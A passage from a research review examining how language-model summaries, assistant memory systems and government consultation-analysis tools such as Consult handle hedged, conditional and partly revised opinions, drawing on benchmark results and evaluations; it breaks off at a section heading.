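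The rates include some very small changes. One original text reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", which counts as an overgeneralisation. Few readers would notice the difference, but a doctor might well act differently after reading that dulaglutide is "safe".

One possible cause is that models rate broad claims as more convincing than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific generics higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked using them for that purpose.

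These results apply to personal opinions only by analogy. Abstracts are edited and state their limits in numbers and named groups, while people qualify their opinions with an "if", an "I suppose" or a question. A model that drops "26 weeks" when summarising a drug trial might still keep "if there are rebates" when summarising an opinion, because the condition is easier to recognise as important.

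Each kind of generalisation has a counterpart in reports of what people think. "Some of the shops" can become "shops", and "rebates would help" can become a demand for rebates. The change of tense could be the most harmful, because "I thought the tax was fair" might become "she thinks the tax is fair", which would leave out her change of mind. Peters and Chin-Yee's study doesn't show how often models make these errors.

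### Newer models

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested models from 2026 on a harder task, in which seven systems searched for sources and wrote long reports with citations. It measured "smoothing", which is when a report draws a conclusion that some of its evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

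For each main conclusion, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

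These rates may be too high. A human annotator scored a sample of 73 conclusions and gave 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had flagged. The rates are also not comparable with Peters and Chin-Yee's, because combining many sources is a different task from shortening one text. Claude models stayed closest to the originals in that earlier study but did worse than GPT-5.6 in this one.

Instructions had a better effect here than in the earlier study. Singha Roy and colleagues told two of the models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, gave them the full text of the documents they had cited, or did both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

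| Model | Original | Instructions | Documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 26 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 44 | 51 | 25 |

The documents made a difference partly because the models had hardly read them. Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited and Luna 19%, and both relied on search results for the rest. A model that summarises a speech normally has the whole speech in its prompt, so it would not drop qualifications for this reason. The instructions might still help, and they asked for something more specific than avoiding inaccuracies in general.

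### What happens to "maybe" and "kind of"

People often work out what they think while they are talking. They say "I kind of feel it might be unfair" when they would write "it may be unfair" or "it is unfair". A partial change of mind can show up in this kind of language before the person is ready to state it plainly.

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied what summarising does to such language. They took transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health and had a small open model, Qwen2 7B, summarise them. Then they counted two kinds of hedge, as a share of all words:

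- Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of", "I feel that" and "I wonder".
- Formal hedges, such as the Japanese for "it is considered that", "not necessarily" and "in some cases".

Conversational hedges were much rarer in the summaries than in the transcripts. Formal hedges were more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so Wake and colleagues conclude that a simple increase in certainty can't explain these changes.

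Counting words has limits, however. A count of certainty words would miss that "The tax is unfair" sounds surer than "I kind of feel the tax might be unfair", because neither sentence contains one. Counting hedges can also exaggerate the loss, because one formal hedge can replace several conversational ones. If a model summarized the second sentence as "she suspects the tax is unfair", it would remove "kind of", "feel" and "might" but preserve her doubt. People also use some conversational hedges out of politeness or habit, and a good summary should leave those out.

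Wake and colleagues asked another language model to judge whether each video was medically sound. It missed one of the 64 misleading videos when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries. Summarising had also removed emotional and social language and made official and technical terms more prominent, so the lost hedges may explain little of the difference.

When a model copied the health-related sentences instead of rewriting them, neither kind of hedge changed significantly. But in a check of eight videos, this method found only 23% of the sentences that one of the researchers considered relevant. An extract from the resident's speech might preserve "maybe a bit less sure" word for word and still omit the sentence about the buses.

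### Leaving speakers out and misreporting them

A summary of a debate can omit a speaker or misreport what the speaker thinks. Standard measures of summary quality are bad at detecting both errors because they compare the summary with the debate as a whole. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with an invented debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks it would be a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

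BERTScore is a common measure of how closely the words in two texts match in meaning. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the whole summary and then to each speaker separately.

| Summary | Whole summary | Average by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A summary that swaps two people's opinions scores higher on the usual measure than an accurate paraphrase. Scoring by speaker ranks the paraphrase higher, but by only 0.06, so a dropped condition would be hard to detect.

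Cunningham and colleagues then applied the method to 50 debates from the European Parliament, with 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries. For each speech, another model read only the summary and reconstructed what the speaker had said, and BERTScore compared the result with the original speech. The comparison has two parts:

- Recall measures how much of the speech survives in the summary. Low recall indicates omission.
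- Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker matches the speech. Low precision indicates distortion.

The scores depended heavily on when a speaker spoke. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's combined scores, and the table gives the values these curves predict. For the last column, the model summarised each speech under headings such as "position", "argument" and "proposal", then summarised all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and finally combined the results.

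| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, summary in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, completely left out many speakers from the middle of debates. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, but having them work in steps did.

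Most of the models, and the Claude models in particular, also represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than other speakers. The gap was mainly in recall, so the summaries left out more of what other speakers said but did not misreport them much more often. The scoring contributes to this pattern, because Cunningham and colleagues gave any speaker missing from a summary a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, so leaving a speaker out lowered recall but not precision.

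When a view is qualified, omission and distortion are hard to separate. Suppose a member says, "I'll vote for this budget if the payments to small farms stay in", and the summary reads, "She supports the budget." The summary's precision would be high because she did express support, and its recall would fall slightly because a few words are missing. But a reader would expect her to vote for the budget even without the farm payments, although she has ruled that out. This would count as a minor omission in the study, even though it misstates her position.

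Summarising in steps might not prevent this either. The template for each speech has headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal, and a space for quotations, but no heading for conditions or doubts. "Supports the budget" would be an acceptable entry under "position".

### Interviews, meetings and chats

Studies of interviews and meetings examine individuals' views more directly, although none of those below follows a person whose view changes. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a human researcher and a model both analysed interviews about health services. In one comparison, both had chosen the same quotations, so the model hadn't missed any important evidence, but it often interpreted the quotations too generally.

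A more serious example comes from *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examines summaries of life-story interviews. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive interactions with white people. The model's summary turned this limited experience into a "hatred for white people", which the interviewee had not expressed.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants answer questions about what people said, using 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. Another model chose the questions and learned from earlier answers which kinds were most likely to cause errors. GPT-5.2-chat gave a poor answer to 5.2% of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini to 15.3%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer errors, because this search found about two and a half times as many as random questioning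 in a comparison on five transcripts.

Four kinds of error among the 1,049 poor answers could change a record of someone's view:

| Error | Share of poor answers |
|---|---|
| Turning a vague remark into a confident claim | 27.3% |
| Attributing a statement to the wrong person | 16.0% |
| Presenting a tentative discussion as a decision | 13.4% |
| Giving the wrong reason for someone's position | 4.0% |

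The first and third together make up about two fifths of the poor answers, and in both the assistant stated something more firmly than the speakers had. Wrong reasons were less common, but they would hide a partial change of mind in which someone keeps a conclusion and changes the reason for it. Khairy and colleagues give the example of an assistant that said a speaker objected to the cost of something when the speaker had objected to how it looked.

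People also voice doubts as questions. "Isn't this a bit hard on poor households?" might come from a supporter of the carbon tax who is starting to waver, or from one who just wants an answer. A summary that reads "She said the tax is hard on poor households" turns her question into an assertion. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) groups this error with exaggeration under "changed meaning", so it doesn't show how common the error is by itself.

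Human annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written of chats between people and an AI assistant. In 29.7% of them, the model had left out at least one whole turn other than a greeting, most often from the middle of the chat. If someone began by supporting a policy, raised doubts halfway through and ended by supporting it on a condition, the doubts would be the part most likely to be left out.

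## Do assistants with memory keep a user's half-revised view?

An assistant with long-term memory also summarises what its users tell it, but it keeps the summary and uses it in later conversations. If the assistant records a change of mind wrongly, the error can affect its advice for months.

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next by itself, so developers add a store of short notes about the user. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe one such system. After each exchange, a language model reads the latest messages, along with a summary of the conversation so far, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar notes in the store, and the model chooses one of four operations:

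- ADD creates a new note.
- UPDATE adds information to an existing note.
- DELETE removes a note that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP ("no operation") leaves the notes as they are.

When the user later asks a question, the system looks up the notes that seem relevant and gives them to the model, which answers from those notes and not from the original conversations.

### Recording a doubt

Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that she prefers nuclear power to other ways of cutting emissions. The assistant stores "prefers nuclear power". In October she says she is "less sure after reading about costs". She hasn't said she prefers anything else, so this is a partial revision.

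If the model chose NOOP, the record would show a missed change, much as in stance datasets where a stance persists until the speaker explicitly updates it. If it did record the doubt, the result would depend on how the system stores changes:

| Method | Notes in October | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | "Unsure about nuclear power because of its costs" | False neutral, and with it an overstated change |
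| Keeping both notes without dates | "Prefers nuclear power" and "Less sure about nuclear power after reading about costs" | A missed or overstated change, if the assistant looks up only one of them |
| Keeping a dated history with strength | "March: prefers nuclear power, no doubts mentioned. October: less sure of this after reading about costs" | The assistant may still misread the history |

A model might overwrite the first note because it treats the doubt as contradicting the preference. Models make this kind of mistake even with simpler facts. In an example from *Memory-R1* (2025), a man adopted a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. Before being trained on the task, the model treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the note about Buddy. After training, it combined the two facts in one note.

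Two undated notes preserve more, but they don't show which came first. A user who had doubts about the cost and then overcame them could end up with nearly the same pair. A dated history solves this problem, provided it records how strongly the user holds the view in her own words. If she says only that she is "less sure", a score such as 60 out of 100 would be a guess, because she hasn't said how sure she was before or is now.

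Developers' instructions to the model also affect what it keeps. *Memory-R2* (2026) tells the model to delete a note only if a new fact proves the note false, "not merely outdated", and *MemGuard* (2026) tells it to choose ADD over UPDATE when in doubt, so as not to overwrite valid history. Both rules would protect the user's original preference. But *Memory-R2* also limits each note to 20 words and one fact, so a model following it might store "prefers nuclear power" and "worries about the cost of nuclear power" separately, and a later lookup could retrieve the preference without the worry.

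### Does a fuller history help?

Mem0 has since stopped updating and deleting notes. It now only adds them, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deleting sometimes removed facts that would have been useful later.

On LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, the system's score for questions about updated information rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The company also changed how the system looks up notes, so keeping old notes may not explain the gain. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions, its lowest category score at the shorter of the two lengths tested. Mem0 gives "How has the user's attitude toward this project shifted?" as an example of a question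 that requires reasoning across many scattered memories, and lists representing change over time as unfinished work.

A system can also link the old and new versions of a note. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoMem, which saves a "patch" whenever a note changes. The patch contains the date, the text before and after, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. In the nuclear power example, the reason would be that the user had read about costs. EvoMem has no separate field for how strongly the user holds a view, so "less sure" would be recorded only if the model included it in the text.

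Xu and colleagues tested EvoMem on 505 multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose preferences can change in strength, scope or conditions. One user prefers intense hiking, avoids it after an injury and then comes to like light trail walks. EvoMem raised the average accuracy of eight models only slightly, from 47.3% to 49.0%. In a breakdown by question type, accuracy on questions about how a preference had developed rose from 46.6% to 51.7%. But the ordinary memory already contained all the evidence needed for 92.2% of those questions, which suggests the main difficulty was finding and using that evidence. The breakdown doesn't separate weakened preferences from reversed ones.

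Old information can also mislead a model, even when it is clearly marked as old. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user first says that visual learning works best for her, then that she prefers reading, and later mentions that "visual" is no longer current. When this reminder came closer to the final question, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old answer. An assistant may therefore need a fairly capable model to read a dated history.

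### Tests that reward replacing the old view

Most memory benchmarks assume that a new preference replaces the old one. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), which introduced BEAM, gives credit in its questions about updates for stating the new value. Memora, the benchmark that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) present in *From Recall to Forgetting*, goes further and penalises answers that use outdated information. Its simulated users add, change and withdraw preferences, activities and goals over periods of up to several months. The score for each answer is

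FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated.

This makes sense for a change of address, but it could penalise an accurate account of a partial revision. Suppose a question about the nuclear power supporter had one current fact, her doubt about costs, and one outdated fact, her preference for nuclear power. Then λ would be 0.5. An assistant that mentioned only the doubt would score 1, while one that mentioned both would score

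1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

Memora has a different example of the same problem. A user who had preferred non-fiction "shifted toward contemporary fiction". Uddin and colleagues counted an assistant's recommendation of a historical biography as an error, even though someone can read more fiction and still enjoy biographies.

However, assistants often keep using preferences after they have changed. When Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations, they attributed 16 to outdated memories. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, found the same tendency in all 25 models they tested. They simulated six months of conversations with each of 360 users and asked the models which of five replies best suited the user's current preferences. If a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

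Models chose the old preference in 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors had been spread evenly. These errors are missed changes, but accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so the models had trouble with the questions in general. Users also mentioned only an event, such as becoming a chief executive, without announcing that their preference had changed, so the model had to infer what they now wanted.

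On a sample of 200 questions, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with reading only the relevant conversations. Accuracy fell when the models answered from their own notes instead of the conversations, from 27.0% to 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58.0% to 42.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, even though they were instructed to record changed preferences. An assistant is therefore more likely to register that a user is less sure if she says so outright than if she only hints at it, but its notes may still lose some of what she said.

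HorizonBench includes only large changes, in which a preference takes a clearly different value. Li and colleagues based the frequency of these changes on a study of 160 people, who rated six preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, which happened after 17.5% of events. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 69.6%. Some one-point changes are probably just inconsistent answers, and there was no comparison group without an event. Even so, small changes seem to be much more common than the large ones the benchmark tests.

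### Measuring how far a view has moved

These benchmarks mostly concern tastes and habits. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) also covers opinions. Each of its 2,400 trajectories follows a scripted user through 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. People wrote 40% of the trajectories and a language model generated the rest. The benchmark has three tracks: keeping up with a user's changing stance, noticing contradictions between sessions, and recognizing whether a revision is based on new evidence.

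After each session, annotators scored the user's position on several related questions from −1 (strongly negative) to +1 (strongly positive). These scores show how far a position moved, but not any conditions the user attached to the change. Myakala and colleagues also discarded generated trajectories in which a user held contradictory positions within one session, which may have removed some users who were simply ambivalent.

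Seven models from 2024 read the sessions and estimated the same scores. The benchmark has four measures:

- Belief revision accuracy (BRA) compares the model's estimate with the user's actual position after new evidence.
- The drift coherence score (DCS) is supposed to show whether the estimate stays stable when there is no new evidence.
- The contradiction resolution rate (CRR) shows how well the model acknowledges and reconciles contradictions, according to human judges.
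- The evidence sensitivity index (ESI) is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate moves by more than 0.15, minus the same share for sessions designed to test drift.

The table gives results for four of the models when they could also look up five earlier sessions. Higher is better on every measure.

| Model | BRA | DCS | CRR | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | +0.42 |
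| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | +0.19 |

BRA can't show whether a model exaggerates partial changes. For a single belief, and leaving out a tiny constant, the formula is

BRA = 1 − |estimate − new position| / |old position − new position|

Suppose the nuclear power supporter moves from 0.8 to 0.3:

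| Model's new estimate | What the estimate implies | BRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No change | 0 |
| 0.55 | Half the real change | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | The real change | 1 |
| 0.05 | One and a half times the real change | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | A stance flip | 0 |

A model that missed a user's doubt completely would get the same score as one that recorded her as an opponent. Researchers could use the annotations to separate these errors by checking whether each estimate moved too little or too far, but the average scores don't distinguish them.

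### Evidence or the assistant's influence?

BeliefShift also distinguishes revision, where a user becomes less sure of nuclear power because she read about its costs, from drift, where she becomes less sure because the assistant keeps hinting that it disagrees. An assistant that can't tell the two apart might record its own influence as the user's opinion. But people also revise their views by thinking them over, without new evidence or pressure, and a model that detected such a change could lose points on ESI.

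The results are weak evidence about drift in practice. The models only read scripted conversations, so they had no opportunity to influence anyone. The DCS formula is also a problem, because it multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual position. If the user's position stayed the same, as it is meant to in this test, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate moved. A score below 1 means the user's position did change a little and the model's estimate tended to move in the same direction, as it would if the model were tracking the user well.

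Myakala and colleagues conclude that models either track real revisions well or resist drift well, but not both. This trade-off may come partly from the formula. They also write that models respond more to conversational pressure than to evidence, especially in politics, but their ESI figures are all positive, including those for politics, and a positive figure means that a model responds more to evidence. BeliefShift's graded annotation would be useful in future tests, but its results are weak evidence about current assistants.

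A much smaller public test set uses coarser labels. It has seven scripted conversations about career choices and marks each belief as going up, down, or up and then down. "Down" could mean either a slight loss of confidence or a complete reversal. But the labels also list pairs of conflicting beliefs, so they can show that someone wants to start a company and still values a secure income, without either belief replacing the other. Seven conversations on one subject are too few to rank models, and scores vary between identical runs. A system that outputs no beliefs also gets full marks for ignoring irrelevant remarks.

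### When to update, keep or ignore

An assistant also has to recognise whether a remark should change its notes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested a related skill with the BeliefTrack benchmark. In one of its two tasks, models see groups of three numbers, learn whether each group fits a hidden rule, and list the rules that are still possible. They should keep the list when new evidence adds nothing, revise it when someone corrects earlier evidence, and ignore irrelevant remarks.

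Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, failed 47% of the tests of keeping the list, 60% of the tests of revising it and 84% of the tests of ignoring irrelevant remarks. A test counted as failed if the model failed any of several attempts. Failures to revise became more common as the gap between the original evidence and its correction grew. Among the irrelevant remarks, appeals to authority caused the most failures.

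These are logic puzzles about what the model itself should conclude, so the failure rates don't apply to notes about a user's opinions. But the results suggest that instructions alone may not be enough. A prompt explaining how to track the evidence made Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse at both keeping and revising the list, while training on the same task reduced those failures to 6% and 8%.

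## What happens to qualified views when governments use models to sort consultation responses?

The user of an assistant can often correct what it has stored about her. Someone who answers a public consultation has less control, because officials combine her answer with thousands of others before they publish the results.

UK central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult* page, analysing them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days and costs around £20 million. The Incubator, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built a tool called Consult that uses language models for much of this work. It has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. The Government Digital Service plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing, according to *Innovation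 and prototyping*.

People usually answer a consultation once, so the main risks are flattening and false neutrals. Missed and overstated changes become possible when officials compare two consultations on the same policy.

### How Consult works

A transparency record from May 2025, DSIT's *Consult*, describes a series of tasks for a language model, at that time GPT-4o:

- **Question expansion:** The model adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense by itself.
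- **Sentiment analysis:** It labels each response according to whether the person agrees or disagrees with the proposal.
- **Topic generation:** It reads the responses in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the topics people raise.
- **Topic condensation:** It removes duplicates and merges similar topics.
- **Topic refinement:** It rewords any topic that implies agreement or disagreement, so that the final list is neutral.
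- **Topic mapping:** It reads each response again, assigns any number of topics from the list and gives a reason for its choice.

In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Neutral wording lets officials count a concern once, whichever side raises it. In later versions, officials edit and approve the list of topics before the model assigns them to responses.

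The record mentions only agreement and disagreement as positions. It doesn't explain what the model should do with a mixed or conditional response.

Consult may no longer use these labels. Its AI functions are in an open-source software package called ThemeFinder, whose code appears in a March 2026 copy of the Incubator for AI's *API reference*. The main function generates, merges, rewords and assigns topics, then identifies responses with detailed evidence. It has no sentiment step, and by default it no longer groups responses by position. The package's download page, the Incubator's *ThemeFinder*, still lists sentiment analysis as the first stage, but that description is probably out of date, since it mentions five stages and then lists six. A September 2025 copy of the Incubator's developer guide, *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, still mentions a test of sentiment analysis,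 so the team probably dropped the step between then and March 2026.

Without the step that labels each response "agree" or "disagree", the model doesn't have to force a conditional supporter into either category. But the output then doesn't include anyone's position unless the consultation also has a tick-box question. People choose their own answers to that question, so a model can't misread them, but a plain yes or no doesn't leave room for a condition either.

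### Following one conditional response

Suppose the government consults on a national carbon tax and a woman writes, "I'd support this tax, but only if households got the money back." Her condition could survive or disappear at several points:

| Step | How the condition could survive | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis (2025 version) | The model keeps her full text for the next step | Her label is "agree" or "disagree", without the condition |
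| Topic generation | The model lists "support depends on rebates" | It lists only "cost to households" |
| Topic condensation | Rebates remain a separate topic | The model merges them into "use of the revenue" |
| Topic refinement | The new wording still mentions rebates | "Support depends on rebates" becomes "rebates for households" |
| Topic mapping | The model's reason mentions that her support depends on rebates | She gets the topic "rebates for households" and nothing else |

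The condition is most at risk during refinement, because that step is meant to remove wording that expresses a stance, and "only if" is part of her stance. Even if every step worked as intended, the results would probably show only that she had mentioned rebates. A man who opposes the tax because he thinks the rebates would never reach tenants could get the same topic. A position label would let officials tell the two apart, but they still couldn't distinguish her from someone who likes the idea of rebates and would back the tax without them.

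Unusual conditions are also more likely to disappear when the model merges topics. The current code generally keeps merging while more than 30 topics remain. An optional function in the package keeps only topics above a certain share, 10% by default. The new search for detailed evidence probably wouldn't help the woman, because it looks for responses with examples, data or detailed reasoning, and she wrote one sentence.

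### The Scottish evaluation

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Policy staff approved a list of topics for each of six questions. Consult assigned topics to the responses, and six reviewers checked and corrected its choices. They left the topics unchanged for 60% of the responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

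F1 here measures how far two lists of topics overlap:

F1 = 2 × topics on both lists / (topics on Consult's list + topics on the reviewer's list)

If Consult gave the carbon tax response the topic "cost to households" and a reviewer added "rebates for households", the F1 score would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. If both chose only "rebates for households", the score would be a perfect 1, even though neither had recorded that her support depended on the rebates. An F1 of 0.76 therefore indicates fairly good agreement about which subjects people raised, but it doesn't measure whether their opinions on those subjects were recorded correctly.

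The reviewers seem to have found this limiting. They added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, and their reasons included needing a way to mark negative sentiment and finding a topic missing from the list. They later found that most of the missing topics had been on a longer list that Consult produced before its final round of merging, and that merging and editing had removed them.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of topics matters more for policy than exact counts, and the reviewers' corrections hardly changed the rankings. On the question with the fewest topics, no topic moved more than one place. But the rarest topic on that question ranked last both times, even though Consult found it in 6 responses and the reviewers found it in 10. A tool could therefore miss a large share of the people who set an unusual condition without changing the ranking.

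### The Work and Pensions evaluation

The largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and employment support. In that test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. For some answers, two reviewers independently checked the topics Consult had assigned, and a single reviewer checked each of the rest.

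| Comparison | Answers | Identical topics | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process, but the design favoured this result because reviewers started from Consult's choices. A reviewer who hurriedly accepted them all would have agreed with Consult perfectly. The design can also favour Consult when reviewers make changes. Suppose Consult assigns topics A and B to a response, then one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer's list has an F1 of 0.8 with Consult's, but the reviewers' lists have an F1 of only 0.67 with each other.

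The two figures also come from different answers, and experts gave feedback on the topics between the two rounds. In a fairer comparison, people would have chosen topics without seeing Consult's.

But the design doesn't guarantee a good score. Consult also sorted responses that people had sent through a campaign website. In the first round, its F1 scores with the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score with each other (0.48). In a second round with a single reviewer, it scored 0.86, a jump the evaluation doesn't explain.

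When reviewers of the main consultation changed Consult's choices, they added topics almost three times as often as they removed them. Consult was therefore more likely to leave out something a person had raised than to add something they hadn't. The check on rankings excluded topics that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so it would have missed many unusual conditions.

### The Department for Transport's tool

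The Department for Transport developed a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the tool runs on Google's Gemini models and that the department now uses it to analyse consultations.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool sorts consultation responses. Language models analyse the responses several times and produce a combined list of main topics, along with rare ones that the department calls "golden insights". Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. Several models then identify which topics each response mentions, and the tool assigns a topic only if most of them agree.

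The search for rare topics could preserve an unusual condition, such as support for a carbon tax only if island ferries are exempt. Majority voting removes any topic that only one model assigned to a response, which could correct that model's mistake or discard a real topic that the other models missed.

The department ran blind tests of the tool, in which analysts had sorted the responses without seeing its output, and live pilots, in which officials saw the output and corrected it.

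| Measure | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human list of topics that the tool found | about 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning topics to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The tests used different consultation questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to officials seeing the output first. But the difference is large enough to suggest that Consult would also have scored lower in a blind test. The tool generally agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, or more, where the department could compare both kinds of agreement. This is better evidence for such tools than the Work and Pensions comparison, because it includes blind tests.

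### Did any evaluation test strength or conditions?

These three evaluations tested topics, but none checked whether a tool had recorded how strongly people held their views or what conditions they set.

An earlier test, which DSIT describes in the transparency record, did cover positions. Two policy advisers each read 200 responses to each of three questions and marked whether each one was for or against the proposal. A senior adviser decided the correct answers. The model matched those answers about 85% of the time, which was comparable to the two advisers.

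The record doesn't break down the other 15% or so. Some of those errors may concern qualified responses, since stance detection models make most of their mistakes near the neutral label. But "for or against" was the only question about position, so a model that labelled the carbon tax response "for" could have been scored as correct without recording the rebates.

The data for a better test may already exist. In the Work and Pensions evaluation, the Incubator for AI compared Consult's scores for people with and without a disability and found almost no difference. Researchers could make the same comparison between conditional and unconditional answers once someone had labelled them.

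### An audit of models sorting US comments

US agencies also have to consider public comments before they make new rules. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined how different models would sort the same 1,260 comments. The comments were about a proposal on which foods shops must stock if they accept payment through SNAP, the federal food assistance programme.

Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) labelled every comment "support" or "oppose" and named its main argument. In the open version, they described the argument in their own words, and the researchers tried five wordings of the prompt. In the other, they chose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same consultation, and each model repeated the task ten times.

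Najera and colleagues grouped labels with similar meanings and took each model's most frequent choice for each comment. The table shows how often the four models agreed.

| Result for a comment | Models' own words | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four named the same argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They named two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They named three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
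| They disagreed on support or oppose | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The models' average accuracy on stance was between 91% and 96% in both versions, measured against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. Accuracy on the expert categories ranged from 41% to 70%. Mistral Medium was the most accurate model on stance in the open version but the least accurate at choosing an expert category, so an agency that picked its model by stance accuracy could have chosen the one worst at identifying people's reasons.

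Najera and colleagues mainly argue that models can agree on who supports a rule and still give officials different accounts of why. They propose an "Interpretive Audit Pipeline", in which an agency runs several models, keeps all their labels and has people read the comments on which the models disagree. They also argue that the expert categories suppressed disagreement without resolving it. With 17 options to choose from, models will pick the same one more often even if they interpret the comments no better.

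The open version probably exaggerates the problem. Many comments make several arguments, but each model could name only one, in a word or two, so two models could both be right and still count as disagreeing. Consult avoids some of this because it can assign several topics to a response. The study also covers only one, fairly technical proposal, and the 150 labelled comments represent one reading of the material.

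The audit did not test conditions either, but one of its examples shows how they could get lost. A convenience store worker opposed the proposal and wrote that shops should not have to display a set number of units of each product at all times, because fresh food would spoil. The models labelled the argument "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, in two cases, "small business impact". If the worker would have accepted the rule without the display requirement, an official could not tell that from "oppose" or any of those labels.

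An audit of this kind would reveal a condition only if some of the models recorded it. If all four labelled the carbon tax response "support" and "rebates", they would agree fully, and the pipeline would give nobody a reason to read the response.

### Human review and the original responses

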